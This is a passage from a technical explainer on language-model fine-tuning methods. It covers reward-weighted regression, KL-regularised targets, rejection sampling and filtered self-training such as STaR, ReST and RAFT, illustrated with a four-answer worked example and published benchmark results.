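Call the right-hand side L(p, q). It falls short of the left-hand side by exactly KL(q‖q*), where q*(y) is p(y)·f(r(y)) divided by its sum over all responses. EM raises L by changing one distribution at a time:

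- **E-step.** Hold p fixed and choose q. The best choice is q*, which closes the gap. It is the model's own distribution, reweighted by f(r).
- **M-step.** Hold q fixed and choose p. Only the term −KL(q‖p) involves p, so the best choice minimises KL(q‖p), which is supervised training on samples from q.

Samples from q aren't available, but a batch drawn from p contains each response roughly in proportion to p(y). Weighting each response by f(r) supplies the missing factor and gives the weighted loss above.

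Neither the E-step nor the M-step can lower L, and L equals log Σ p·f after every E-step, so Σ p·f cannot fall from one round to the next. With f(r) = r, the sum is the model's mean reward, which gives Dayan and Hinton's guarantee that mean reward never falls. With f(r) = exp(r/β), the sum is the mean of exp(r/β), which is a different goal from mean reward if rewards are noisy.

The exponential choice also turns the bound into a familiar expression:

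L(p, q) = E_q[r]/β − KL(q‖p)

If p is the reference model, this is the KL-regularised objective J(q) divided by β. Reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty holds p at π0 and trains the network as q, whereas in reward-weighted regression the trained network is p. Weighting the samples performs the E-step exactly, apart from sampling error, and the network is then trained to fit the resulting q. In any later round, p is no longer the reference model.

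### Repeated rounds and the loss of the anchor

In the first round p is π0, so q* is π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, the tilted distribution π*. The M-step minimises the forward KL divergence KL(π*‖π), so one round of reward-weighted regression with exponential weights has the same optimum as KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The developer doesn't need to compute Z, because dividing the weights by their sum has the same effect. For the four answers at β = 1, the unnormalised weights are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09.

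A finite batch only approximates the target. If a developer draws 20 responses, there is a 36% chance that D is not among them, and then no weight can raise its probability. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, commonly measured as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A batch of 100 responses from the reference model is equivalent to about 38 equally weighted ones at β = 1, and about 11 at β = 0.5.

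Running more rounds is a natural response to this problem, but it changes the target. The second round samples from a model that already equals π* (if the first fit was perfect) and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After t rounds the model is proportional to

π0(y) · exp( t·r(y)/β )

which is the tilted distribution for a penalty of β/t. In the example, two rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same target as one round at β = 0.5, with D at 0.649. Each round restrains drift only from the model that produced its samples, so the tie to the original reference model weakens as the rounds go on. This is the multiplicative rule that describes idealised training without any penalty, with 1/β as the step size.

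The second round does reduce the sampling problem. The first model produces D more often than the reference model does, and 100 of its responses are equivalent to about 60 equally weighted ones. Two moderate rounds therefore use their samples much more efficiently than one extreme round with the same target. To get this benefit at the original β, a developer can multiply each weight by π0(y)/p(y), where p is the model that produced the sample. This cancels the earlier tilts and keeps the target at π*. Starting each fine-tuning run from the base model, as Singh and colleagues do, does not cancel the tilts, because the target depends on which model produced the samples.

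### Exponential and linear weights

Both kinds of weight appear in the literature under the name reward-weighted regression, and their targets differ.

| Weight | Rounds | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL(π‖π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(r) | 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0.53 |
| exp(r) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.264 | 0.649 | 2.55 | 1.65 |
| r | 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 1.80 | 0.78 |
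| r | 2 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.333 | 2.11 | 1.05 |
| r + 1 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.343 | 0.257 | 0.114 | 1.20 | 0.12 |

Linear weights remove A in the first round because its reward is zero, and later rounds cannot bring it back. The linear target also diverges more than necessary for the reward it achieves. It needs 0.78 nats to reach a mean reward of 1.80, whereas a tilted distribution can reach the same mean with about 0.57. Since r = exp(log r), weighting by r is the same as tilting by log r at β = 1, so the linear target is the KL-regularised optimum for the reward log r rather than r. Taking the logarithm shrinks the gap between C and D from 1 to 0.41 and gives A a reward of minus infinity.

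Linear and exponential weights also respond differently when rewards are rescaled or shifted. Multiplying all rewards by ten has no effect on the linear target but makes the exponential one far more selective. Adding a constant has no effect on the exponential target but changes the linear one, as the last row of the table shows. Le Roux and colleagues prove more generally that adding a positive constant to the rewards adds that constant times KL(μ‖π) to the loss, where μ is the distribution that produced the samples. This penalty pulls the policy back towards μ. With r + 1, the target mixes the linear target and the reference model in a ratio of three to four. A developer who shifts rewards only to make them positive therefore also adds a KL penalty, which grows with the size of the shift.

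With linear weights, the first gradient step of each round matches an unpenalised policy-gradient step exactly. The policy is still the model that produced the samples, so the gradient of the weighted objective is E_π[r·∇log π]. In the first round this also equals the KL-penalised gradient, because the gradient of the penalty is zero at the reference model. From the second step on, policy-gradient training samples from the updated policy, while reward-weighted regression continues with the old batch. Singh and colleagues identify this as the key distinction between the two. If the developer drew a new batch after every gradient step, reward-weighted regression with linear weights would be unpenalised policy-gradient training.

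### Convergence, and what it converges to

EM guarantees only that its objective does not fall, so it could still get stuck at a poor policy. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, were the first to prove that this does not happen under certain assumptions. In their setting, an agent may act many times, and each round multiplies the probability of an action by the expected return from taking it, divided by the average expected return in that state. For a single choice among answers, this is the relative payoff procedure, and each round raises the mean reward by the variance of the reward divided by its mean. For the reference model, the increase is 0.79/0.75, or 1.05, which explains the rise from 0.75 to 1.80.

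The proof assumes that:

- all rewards are strictly positive and bounded, and the weights are linear in them;
- the policy can be any distribution at all, with no neural network limiting it;
- each update uses exact expected returns instead of estimates from samples;
- the starting policy gives every action a positive probability;
- the sets of states and actions are finite, or at least closed and bounded, with rewards and transitions that vary continuously.

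Under these conditions, the policy converges to one that maximises expected return. If there are finitely many states and actions, the gap between its expected return and the maximum shrinks at least geometrically. Štrupl and colleagues show this in a small grid world that meets the assumptions, where the return rises smoothly to its optimum.

The global optimum in the theorem is the maximum of expected reward, with no KL term. Repeated reward-weighted regression therefore ends in distribution collapse, and a developer who wants π* has to stop early or correct the weights. The weights affect how quickly the distribution collapses. D reaches about 95% after four rounds with weights exp(r), ten rounds with weights r, and fourteen with weights r + 1. Štrupl and colleagues point out that shifting rewards upwards can slow convergence, as Dayan and Hinton had observed.

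At least two of the assumptions fail for a language model, because its network can represent only some distributions and its updates rely on samples. Štrupl and colleagues expect convergence to a local optimum at best when a network represents the policy.

The restriction to linear weights matters because a nonlinear transformation of the reward can change which policy is best. Peters and Schaal required a transformation that leaves the best policy unchanged, and assumed that any strictly monotonic one would do this. Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample with two options. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 2 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.67. If the weight is 3 to the power of the reward, the average weight is 3 for the first option and (1/3)·9 + (2/3)·1 = 3.67 for the second. Repeated rounds then lead to the second option, even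 though its average reward is lower.

This also limits the equivalence with KL-regularised reinforcement learning. A response's score may vary from one grading to the next, for example when a human rates it. Reinforcement learning then depends only on the average score, and its target multiplies π0 by the exponential of that average. Reward-weighted regression multiplies π0 by the average of the exponentials, which is larger for a response whose scores vary more. The two targets are the same only if each response has a fixed reward. Averaging several gradings before computing the weight reduces the discrepancy. In the counterexample, using the true averages gives weights of 3 and 2.08, with the larger weight on the better option.

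### When the model cannot match its target

The formulas so far apply when the M-step fits its target exactly. When the network cannot do that, forward and reverse KL fits produce different policies. Suppose the model must give A and C the same probability, and B and D the same probability. At β = 0.5 the target probabilities for A, B, C and D are 0.016, 0.071, 0.264 and 0.649, which this model cannot represent.

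| Fit | A and C, each | B and D, each | Mean reward | J at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward (reward-weighted regression) | 0.140 | 0.360 | 1.72 | 1.426 |
| Reverse (reinforcement learning) | 0.116 | 0.384 | 1.77 | 1.429 |

The forward fit gives each pair the ordinary average of its two target probabilities. The reverse fit uses the geometric average, the square root of their product, and rescales the total to 1. A geometric average is small whenever either number is small. The target gives A very little probability, so the reverse fit produces A less often than the forward fit does, but it also takes more probability away from C.

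In this case the difference in J is tiny, but it can be large when the target gives a response zero probability. The linear target of 0, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 excludes A. A forward fit to it still gives A and C 0.20 each, because it must give C some probability. A reverse fit must give A zero probability, so it also gives C zero and divides all the probability between B and D. The mean reward is 1.6 for the forward fit and 2.0 for the reverse fit. Which policy is preferable depends on whether producing a bad answer is worse than losing a good one.

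The rule for combining rounds also fails when the model is restricted. Two rounds of forward fitting at β = 1 give this model probabilities of 0.123 and 0.377, whereas one round at β = 0.5 gives 0.140 and 0.360. The results differ because the second round starts from the first round's approximate fit, and the errors of the two fits do not cancel.

### Supervised fine-tuning as a lower bound

Developers often fine-tune on a curated collection of good responses without computing any rewards. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) treat curation as a reward of 1 for each response kept and 0 for each one discarded. They use an inequality from earlier work on reward-weighted regression to relate supervised training to the expected reward, without a KL penalty.

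Let μ be the distribution that produced the responses before curation. The policy's mean reward is E_μ[(π/μ)·r], as long as the policy produces only responses that μ can also produce. Every positive number x satisfies x ≥ 1 + log x, and putting π/μ in place of x gives

E_π[r] ≥ E_μ[ r·(1 + log(π/μ)) ]

Only the term E_μ[r·log π] on the right-hand side depends on the policy, and it is the objective of reward-weighted regression with linear weights. With rewards of 0 and 1, it is the ordinary supervised objective on the responses with reward 1. Supervised fine-tuning on curated data therefore maximises a lower bound on the expected reward.

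The bound is exact when π equals μ and loosens as π moves away from μ. In the four-answer example, with μ = π0 and the original rewards, the bound is highest at the linear target, where it is 1.34 and the actual mean reward is 1.80. The policy that always answers D has a mean reward of 3, but its bound is minus infinity because it gives no probability to B and C, which also earn some reward. Maximising the bound once therefore improves on the reference model but cannot find the best policy.

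Qin and Springenberg illustrate the shortfall with a choice between two levers. The left lever succeeds half the time and the right lever always succeeds, and the data come from someone who pulls each equally often. After filtering, one-third of the remaining pulls are left and two-thirds are right. A policy trained on them copies those proportions and succeeds 5/6 of the time, although always pulling the right lever would succeed every time.

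They tighten the bound by choosing another distribution q and applying the inequality to π/q instead of π/μ. The training objective becomes

E_μ[ (q/μ)·r·log π ]

with an importance weight q/μ on each response. The new bound is exact when π equals q, so they make q a delayed copy of the policy. Weighting samples from μ by q/μ has the same average effect as sampling from q, so updating q after each fit amounts to another round of reward-weighted regression on stored data. For the levers, a second round moves the proportions to 1/5 and 4/5, a third moves them to 1/9 and 8/9, and the policy ends up always pulling right. As with repeated rounds on fresh samples, the policy collapses onto one option, as Qin and Springenberg acknowledge.

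Each weight is a product of one ratio per token, so for long texts it can become enormous or vanish. Qin and Springenberg clip and smooth the weights to limit this. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 curated reasoning traces and compared it with an ordinary supervised model. Their model scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the supervised model scored 56.7%, a difference of three problems out of thirty. On a set of graduate-level science questions the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%, and on an easier mathematics test they were almost equal. The traces came from a Gemini model whose probabilities were not available, so Qin and Springenberg used their own starting model in place of μ. Their weights therefore differed from those in the bound, and the gains are weak evidence that tightening the bound helped. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025),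 by a separate group, reports that the method trained much like the paper's own method but ended with slightly lower performance.

*GFT* (2026) connects supervised training with reinforcement learning by an exact identity instead of a bound. The supervised gradient for a demonstration y* equals a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing y* exactly, multiplied by 1/π(y*). *GFT* concludes from this that supervised fine-tuning resembles reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward and high variance. The identity is correct, but the variance would arise only if training relied on sampling y* from the policy, and ordinary supervised training takes y* from the data set. The factor 1/π(y*) also changes as the policy changes, so the identity does not show that supervised training maximises the expected exact-match reward.

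In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) use the lower bound to analyse Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a related method that weights each demonstration by its current probability under the model. They state that this weighting makes the bound strictly tighter whenever those probabilities differ. This claim cannot hold in every case if one keeps the constant terms, because the ordinary bound is already exact when the policy equals μ. Their explanation of the method's instability does not depend on the claim. Demonstrations that already have high probability under the model get more weight, which raises their probability further, and the model drifts from its starting point while learning from fewer and fewer examples.

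Their remedy is to add a KL penalty, KL(π0‖π), with a coefficient of 0.05. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 10,000 medical questions and tested it on three medical tests. Its average accuracy was 31.4% before training, 33.4% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 29.2% with the probability weights, and 42.0% with both the weights and the penalty. For a Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics, the weights alone raised the average from 16.7% under ordinary fine-tuning to 27.8%, and the penalty added only one more point. Adding the penalty to ordinary fine-tuning did not help in either domain, which fits their explanation that the penalty helps by restraining the drift that the weights cause.

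## Rejection sampling and fine-tuning on filtered samples

Reward-weighted regression trains on every response in a batch and weights each one according to its reward. A developer can instead discard some responses and train on the rest with equal weight. Papers on language models use the term "rejection sampling" for several versions of this method, although the versions have different target distributions.

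In statistics, rejection sampling draws samples from one distribution and discards each with a chosen probability, so that the remaining samples exactly follow another distribution. In work on mathematical reasoning, the term often means keeping every response that passes a test, such as having the correct final answer. In Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant and in the Llama 2 report, it means drawing a batch of responses and keeping the best one or the best few, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*.

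In the four-answer example, D makes up 29% of the retained samples under the exact method at β = 1, 25% under a reward threshold of 2, and 19% under best-of-four. A makes up 15%, 0% and 6%, respectively.

### Exact rejection sampling

Let r_max be the highest reward that any response can have. The procedure draws a response y from the reference model and accepts it with probability

exp( (r(y) − r_max)/β )

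If it does not accept y, it discards it and draws again. The accepted responses are exact samples from the tilted distribution π*. To prove this, note that the probability of drawing y and then accepting it is

π0(y) · exp( (r(y) − r_max)/β ) = Z · exp(−r_max/β) · π*(y)

because π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) is Z·π*(y). Since π* sums to 1, adding this up over all responses gives an overall acceptance rate of Z·exp(−r_max/β). Dividing the probability for y by the overall rate leaves π*(y), which is therefore the probability that an accepted response is y. The procedure itself never uses Z.

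At β = 1, rejection sampling accepts A 5% of the time, B 14%, C 37% and D always. The overall acceptance rate is 3.428·exp(−3), or about 17%, so each accepted response takes about six draws on average. A batch of 100 responses yields about 17 accepted ones, whereas weighting the same batch gives an effective sample size of about 38. But accepted responses need no weights, so a developer can show them to users directly or use them in another training method.

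The acceptance rate falls as β shrinks, because the same shortfall in reward then reduces the chance of acceptance more. C is one unit below the best reward, and its chance of being accepted is 61% at β = 2, 37% at β = 1 and 2% at β = 0.25. The overall rate falls from 36% to 17% to 5.3%. It cannot fall below 5% here, since D is always accepted and the reference model produces it 5% of the time. A language model may almost never produce its highest-reward response, in which case the overall rate can approach zero.

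The KL divergence of the target from the reference model also limits the acceptance rate, which is 1/M, where M is the largest value of π*(y)/π0(y). KL(π*‖π0) is an average of the logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most log M, and the acceptance rate is at most exp(−KL(π*‖π0)). At a divergence of 10 nats, the procedure accepts fewer than one response in 22,000.

Developers rarely know r_max. If they overestimate it, the accepted responses still follow the target distribution, but fewer samples are accepted. Using 4 instead of 3 in the example cuts the acceptance rate from 17% to 6%. Underestimating r_max changes the distribution. With a value of 2, C and D are always accepted, and the accepted responses follow the tilted distribution for a reward capped at 2, which lowers D's share from 29% to 13%.

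### Statistical rejection sampling in RSO

Liu and colleagues base a training method, statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), on exact rejection sampling. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) usually learns from comparisons between responses that other models generated, but they argue that estimating π* should involve comparisons between responses from π* itself.

"Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization" first trains a reward model on human preferences and defines a response's reward as the log-odds that it beats a baseline response from the reference model. For each prompt, the method draws 64 candidates from the reference model and selects eight by rejection sampling, with β = 0.5 and the highest reward among the remaining candidates in place of r_max. A candidate whose reward is one unit below the highest then has a 14% chance of acceptance on each pass.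 After each pass, the method removes the accepted candidates and recalculates the maximum, repeating until it has eight. It then pairs the eight responses, uses the reward model to label the winner of each pair, and trains the language model on the labelled pairs with a loss like DPO's.

As β approaches zero, this selection returns the eight candidates with the highest rewards, which is what "rejection sampling" means in the Llama 2 paper. When β is very large, it returns eight at random. Liu and colleagues prove that the selection becomes exact as the number of candidates goes to infinity, but with 64 candidates it can't reproduce a target that favours responses too rare to appear among them. The candidates also come from a sharpened version of the reference model, because the sampler uses a temperature of 0.7 and considers only the 40 most probable tokens at each step.

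DPO has the same optimum for any source of pairs that covers all the responses, provided that the policy can fit that optimum exactly. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) goes too far in repeating the argument that estimating π* theoretically requires data from π*. The source does matter with finite data or a restricted model. The optimum depends on the coefficient inside the loss, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.05. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, training therefore moves the policy toward the tilted distribution for a penalty of 0.05, which is far more concentrated than the distribution that supplied the training pairs.

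The experiments compared sources of preference pairs while keeping the loss the same. A larger model judged the outputs of each trained 770-million-parameter model against the texts from supervised training. On summaries of Reddit posts, the model won 67.7% of comparisons when trained on the original human preferences, 69.0% when trained on pairs from the reference model and 71.9% when trained on rejection-sampled pairs. On dialogue, the figures were 24.0%, 39.6% and 41.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from labelling the model's own responses rather than from rejection sampling. Human raters favoured rejection sampling more clearly when choosing the best of the three summaries. They picked the one from the rejection-sampled pairs 48% of the time, against 21% for the original preferences and 10% for the reference model's pairs.

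### A filter as conditioning

A filter is simpler than exact rejection sampling because it involves no chance. It keeps a response that passes and discards one that fails. Let s be the pass rate, the probability that a sample from the reference model passes. The kept responses follow the distribution

p(y) = π0(y)/s if y passes, and 0 if it fails

The distribution p is the reference model conditioned on the response passing the filter. With a threshold of 2 in the example, C and D pass, s is 0.20, and p gives C 0.75 and D 0.25, which keeps their original odds of three to one. The divergence from the reference model is log(1/s), or 1.61 nats, because every response that passes becomes 1/s times as probable.

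Among all distributions that never fail, p is the closest to the reference model. For any such distribution q,

KL(q‖π0) = log(1/s) + KL(q‖p)

and the last term is zero only when q is p. But p is not the cheapest way to raise the original reward. Its mean reward is 2.25, which a tilted distribution can reach with about 1.14 nats. The filter spends the extra divergence on removing A and B completely while doing nothing to favour D over C.

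If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, p is the limit of π* as β approaches zero. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that, at a given β, π* still fails with probability exactly ε/(s + ε), where ε = (1 − s)·exp(−1/β). With s = 0.20, this probability is 60% at β = 1, 35% at β = 0.5 and about 0.02% at β = 0.1.

Filtering therefore eliminates failures no matter how far the target diverges from the reference model. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the filtered target always solves it, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 4.6 nats. The KL-regularised target at β = 1 solves it only 2.7% of the time.

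### Five training algorithms

Several methods sample from a model, filter the samples and fine-tune on those that remain. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced STaR in *STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning* (2022). Three more methods followed in 2023. Dong, Xiong and colleagues introduced RAFT in *RAFT*; *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* introduced rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT); and Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues introduced ReST in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. Singh and colleagues then simplified ReST into ReST-EM.

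| Method | Samples for each prompt | Training data | Weights at the start of each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | One answer with its reasoning; after a failure, a second attempt with the correct answer as a hint | Attempts that end in the correct answer | Original model |
| RFT | Many | Correct solutions with different calculations, plus the original data | Pretrained model; one round only |
| RAFT | K | The response with the highest reward | Current model |
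| ReST | Many | Responses and original data above a rising threshold | Current model |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | Correct responses, at most ten per problem | Base model |

ReST-EM is closest to plain conditioning. With a right-or-wrong reward, its loss is the same as that of reward-weighted regression with weights of 0 and 1, except that ReST-EM keeps at most ten correct solutions per problem. This limit stops easy problems, which yield many correct solutions, from dominating the training data.

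STaR differs more because it uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If each of the four answers were a single token, greedy decoding would return A every time, and C and D would never enter the training data, although 20% of ordinary samples pass. Zelikman and colleagues found that training on correct attempts alone eventually stalls, because problems that the model fails provide no training signal. For these problems, STaR gives the model the correct answer as a hint, has it write reasoning that leads to that answer, and then removes the hint from the training example. These examples come from the model conditioned on a hint, which can differ greatly from the model conditioned on success. When Singh and colleagues tried hints, they got many more solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning.

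RFT keeps only correct solutions that differ in the form or order of their equations, which spreads the target's probability more evenly than conditioning on correctness would. If a developer kept one copy of each passing answer in the example, C and D would each get half of the probability. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes a version of RFT in which a stronger model, such as GPT-4, writes the candidate solutions. The target is then the stronger model conditioned on correctness, so the method no longer corresponds to a KL penalty towards the student's own starting point.

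ReST was designed for a reward model with graded scores. In a Grow step, ReST samples many translations of each sentence, scores them and adds them to the original human translations. Each Improve step trains the model on the part of this collection that scores above a threshold, which rises from one step to the next. Gulcehre and colleagues used thresholds such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so ReST reuses one collection for several Improve steps before drawing a new one. Because the human translations stay in the mixture, the target can include good responses that the model would never have produced.

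RAFT uses only the order of the rewards within a prompt, so rescaling the rewards changes nothing. In the ideal case, it ends with a policy that produces only the highest-reward response. Dong and colleagues also describe an optional version that ranks responses by r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π0(y)), the reward minus each response's contribution to the KL penalty. At π* this quantity is the same for every response, so picking the best of K with ties broken at random gives an ordinary sample from π*, and the expected training update is zero. RAFT with this ranking can therefore stay at the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, even though its loss is supervised. It may not settle there if each round fits its data fully, because ranking ignores the size of a difference, and a rare response with a tiny advantage would become almost K times as probable in one round.

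### What later rounds can add

If a model fits its filtered data perfectly, it produces only responses that pass the filter. A second round with the same filter then keeps every response, so training does not change the model. In reward-weighted regression with exponential weights, by contrast, a second round shifts the distribution further towards high-reward responses.

Raising the threshold changes the target. In the example, a threshold of 1 leaves B, C and D with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A threshold of 2 gives C 0.75 and D 0.25, and a threshold of 3 leaves only D. With perfect fitting, the final target depends only on the last threshold, but the intermediate ones can still make training easier. Only 5% of the reference model's samples have a reward of 3, compared with 25% of samples from a model trained with a threshold of 2. Reusing one collection of samples, as ReST does,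 removes this benefit, but the model still trains on larger subsets before the small set of very good responses. Gulcehre and colleagues also lower the learning rate at each step, because language models overfit small data sets quickly.

In practice, training fits the filtered samples imperfectly, so repeated rounds with a fixed filter can still help. More rounds can reduce any failures that remain on training problems after the first. Learning from solved problems can also make unsolved ones easier. With 32 samples, a problem with a pass rate of 1% has a 28% chance of yielding at least one correct solution. If training on other problems raises its pass rate to 5%, the chance becomes 81%. This improvement comes from sharing weights across problems, so a calculation for one prompt cannot predict it.

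Repeated rounds can also reduce variety, even when the filter treats all correct answers alike. One cause is the sampling temperature. Singh and colleagues use 0.7, which exaggerates existing differences in probability. If C and D are single tokens, the first round changes their odds from 3 to 1 to about 4.8 to 1, and the second makes them about 9.4 to 1. A fixed filter leaves a fitted model unchanged only if the program samples from the model's actual distribution.

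Chance has a similar effect. If a model copied the exact proportions in a batch of ten correct responses, the probability that two of its responses differ would fall by 10% per round on average, to 73% of its starting value after three rounds. The model would also never again produce an answer that was missing from one batch.

A filter also keeps successful attempts however the model achieved them, including by lucky guesses. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), which calls ReST common in post-training, adapts it for a group of models that can answer a question, search for information or ask one another. Its method first finds sequences of actions that reliably lead to good rewards, then picks the best attempt that follows such a sequence. This filter needs several attempts because a single success could be luck.

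### Restarting from the base weights

ReST-EM fine-tunes the base model afresh in every round, while ReST continues from the current model. Singh and colleagues restart to limit drift from the base model, which is also the purpose of a KL penalty. Unlike a KL penalty, restarting does not change the optimum, because the supervised loss has no term that penalises moving away from the base model. If the filtered data contain only the answer D, a sufficiently flexible network trained for long enough will always answer D, whichever weights it started from.

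Restarting can help because real training is short and a network's weights affect many tasks. A model that restarts each round carries only that round's updates, rather than the accumulated updates from every round. Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing on PaLM 2-S*, a version of Google's PaLM 2 for code. The two methods performed similarly on APPS, the programming problems used for training, but restarting did much better on HumanEval, a separate programming test.

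### Results on translation, mathematics and code

Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on German-to-English translation. The supervised model had a mean reward of 70.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on its own unfiltered samples together with the human data raised this only to 71.9, as expected without selection. Four Improve steps raised it to 77.8, and a second Grow step with three more Improve steps raised it to 83.1. The reinforcement-learning method PPO reached 71.6 with about as much data as one Grow step. PPO barely improved the reward it was trained on, so this run is weak evidence of what a well-tuned PPO run could do. Human raters also preferred ReST's translations to the supervised model's, so the gains weren't confined to the reward model's scores.

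STaR had already shown that fine-tuning a model on its own samples, filtered only by whether the final answer was correct, could improve its reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues applied this method to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. It reached 72.5% accuracy, 12.5 points above the same model trained to answer without reasoning and close to the 73.0% of a model thirty times as large. On addition problems, accuracy reached 89.5% after sixteen rounds of sampling and fine-tuning, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without written reasoning.

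In 2023, Singh and colleagues tested larger models on competition problems from MATH and introductory problems from APPS. On MATH, ReST-EM raised test accuracy by 5.9 percentage points for PaLM 2-S and 6.3 for the larger PaLM 2-L. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 points for PaLM 2-S* and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. Singh and colleagues emphasise that the larger models gained more, in contrast to the diminishing returns reported in the original RFT work, but the differences are under one point.

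Most of the improvement came in the first round. Later rounds added a little on MATH, but test performance on APPS fell in the second round. Performance on the training problems kept rising on both datasets, which suggests overfitting. Overfitting plausibly set in sooner on APPS because it had fewer training problems, 2,342 compared with 7,500 for MATH.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the extra rounds mattered or only the extra data by running a single round on MATH with three times as many solutions per problem. PaLM 2-L scored 40.3%, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Drawing new samples from an improved model therefore seems to have helped, although the differences are small and variation between training runs could account for part of them. In another experiment, training on 4,000 problems gave a slightly worse result than training on 2,000, which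 they said might be due to variation in fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning on its own filtered solutions, PaLM 2-L was more likely than the base model to solve a problem at least once in K attempts, for every K tested, though its advantage was usually largest at K = 1. Taking the most common answer among 64 samples gave 48.8% accuracy on MATH after fine-tuning, compared with 44.0% before. The model also improved more when trained on its own correct solutions than on human-written ones, even with one solution per problem on the same roughly 5,000 problems. A likely reason is that its own solutions require smaller changes to its distribution.

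### Filtered fine-tuning as a forward KL fit

Kruszewski and colleagues proved in December 2025 that filtered fine-tuning is a forward KL fit to p, the reference model conditioned on passing. Let v(y) be 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails. Only the policy changes during training, so

∇KL(p‖π) = −E_p[∇log π(y)] = −(1/s)·E_π0[v(y)·∇log π(y)]

The second step uses p(y) = π0(y)·v(y)/s to replace an average over p with an average over the reference model's samples. The result is the gradient of ordinary supervised training on the samples that pass, multiplied by 1/s. For a single prompt, this factor only changes the size of the gradient step. The proof assumes unlimited samples from π0, but real filtered fine-tuning uses a finite pool that the model can overfit.

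Generative Distributional Control instead uses an on-policy forward fit, which weights fresh samples from the current policy by p(y)/π(y). For a given prompt, the two methods have the same expected gradient apart from the factor 1/s. The on-policy version wastes fewer samples as the policy improves, and it can always draw new ones.

A forward fit has to balance two kinds of error. Let a be the policy's pass rate and π_pass the distribution of its responses that pass. Then

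KL(p‖π) = −log a + KL(p‖π_pass)

The first term penalises failure, and the second penalises changes to the odds among correct answers. A policy that gives A, B, C and D probabilities 0.10, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.20 fails 20% of the time but keeps the right odds between C and D, and its forward divergence is 0.22. A policy that answers C 99% of the time and D 1% never fails, but its forward divergence is 0.60 because it gives D too little probability. Minimising forward divergence therefore favours the first policy, even though training that maximises the pass rate favours the second.

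The reverse divergence KL(π‖p) is infinite for any policy that can fail, because p gives failures zero probability. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore use a family of divergences with a parameter α between 0 and 1. As α approaches 0, the divergence approaches forward KL. As α approaches 1, the penalty for failing grows without limit, and minimising the divergence becomes almost the same as maximising the pass rate.

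They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They used about 10,000 problems for training and another 200 for testing. They measured accuracy on a single attempt, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, and the variety (measured as entropy) of the earlier results that the proofs relied on.

| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts | Variety |
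|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |

Raising α increased accuracy but reduced coverage. Compared with the untrained model, the model trained with α = 0.999 was right more often on one attempt but solved fewer problems in 256 attempts. GRPO without a penalty had a similar effect. It made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but some hard ones became unsolvable within 256 attempts. The forward fit covered only three more of the 200 problems than the untrained model, but fourteen more than GRPO without a penalty.

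Kruszewski and colleagues' model with α = 0 has the same target and direction of fit as filtered fine-tuning, but it was trained on fresh samples, with a limit on very large weights. Because they did not run filtered fine-tuning, the model's results are indirect evidence that filtered fine-tuning would preserve variety, and do not cover the effects of training on a finite pool.

They attribute the loss of variety to the reverse direction of the fit, not to the target itself, which GX-Chen and colleagues had blamed. The table only partly supports their explanation. GRPO without a penalty has no unique target, so nothing in its objective favours keeping the original odds. GRPO with β = 0.1 is a reverse KL fit to a definite target, yet its accuracy, coverage and variety were close to those of the forward fit. In this experiment, the penalty appears to have mattered more than the direction of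 the divergence.

The settings may also have changed the path of training more than its endpoint. Kruszewski and colleagues propose separating the two effects by starting with a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, the path would be at least partly responsible.

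## Right-or-wrong rewards: what each method maximises across many prompts

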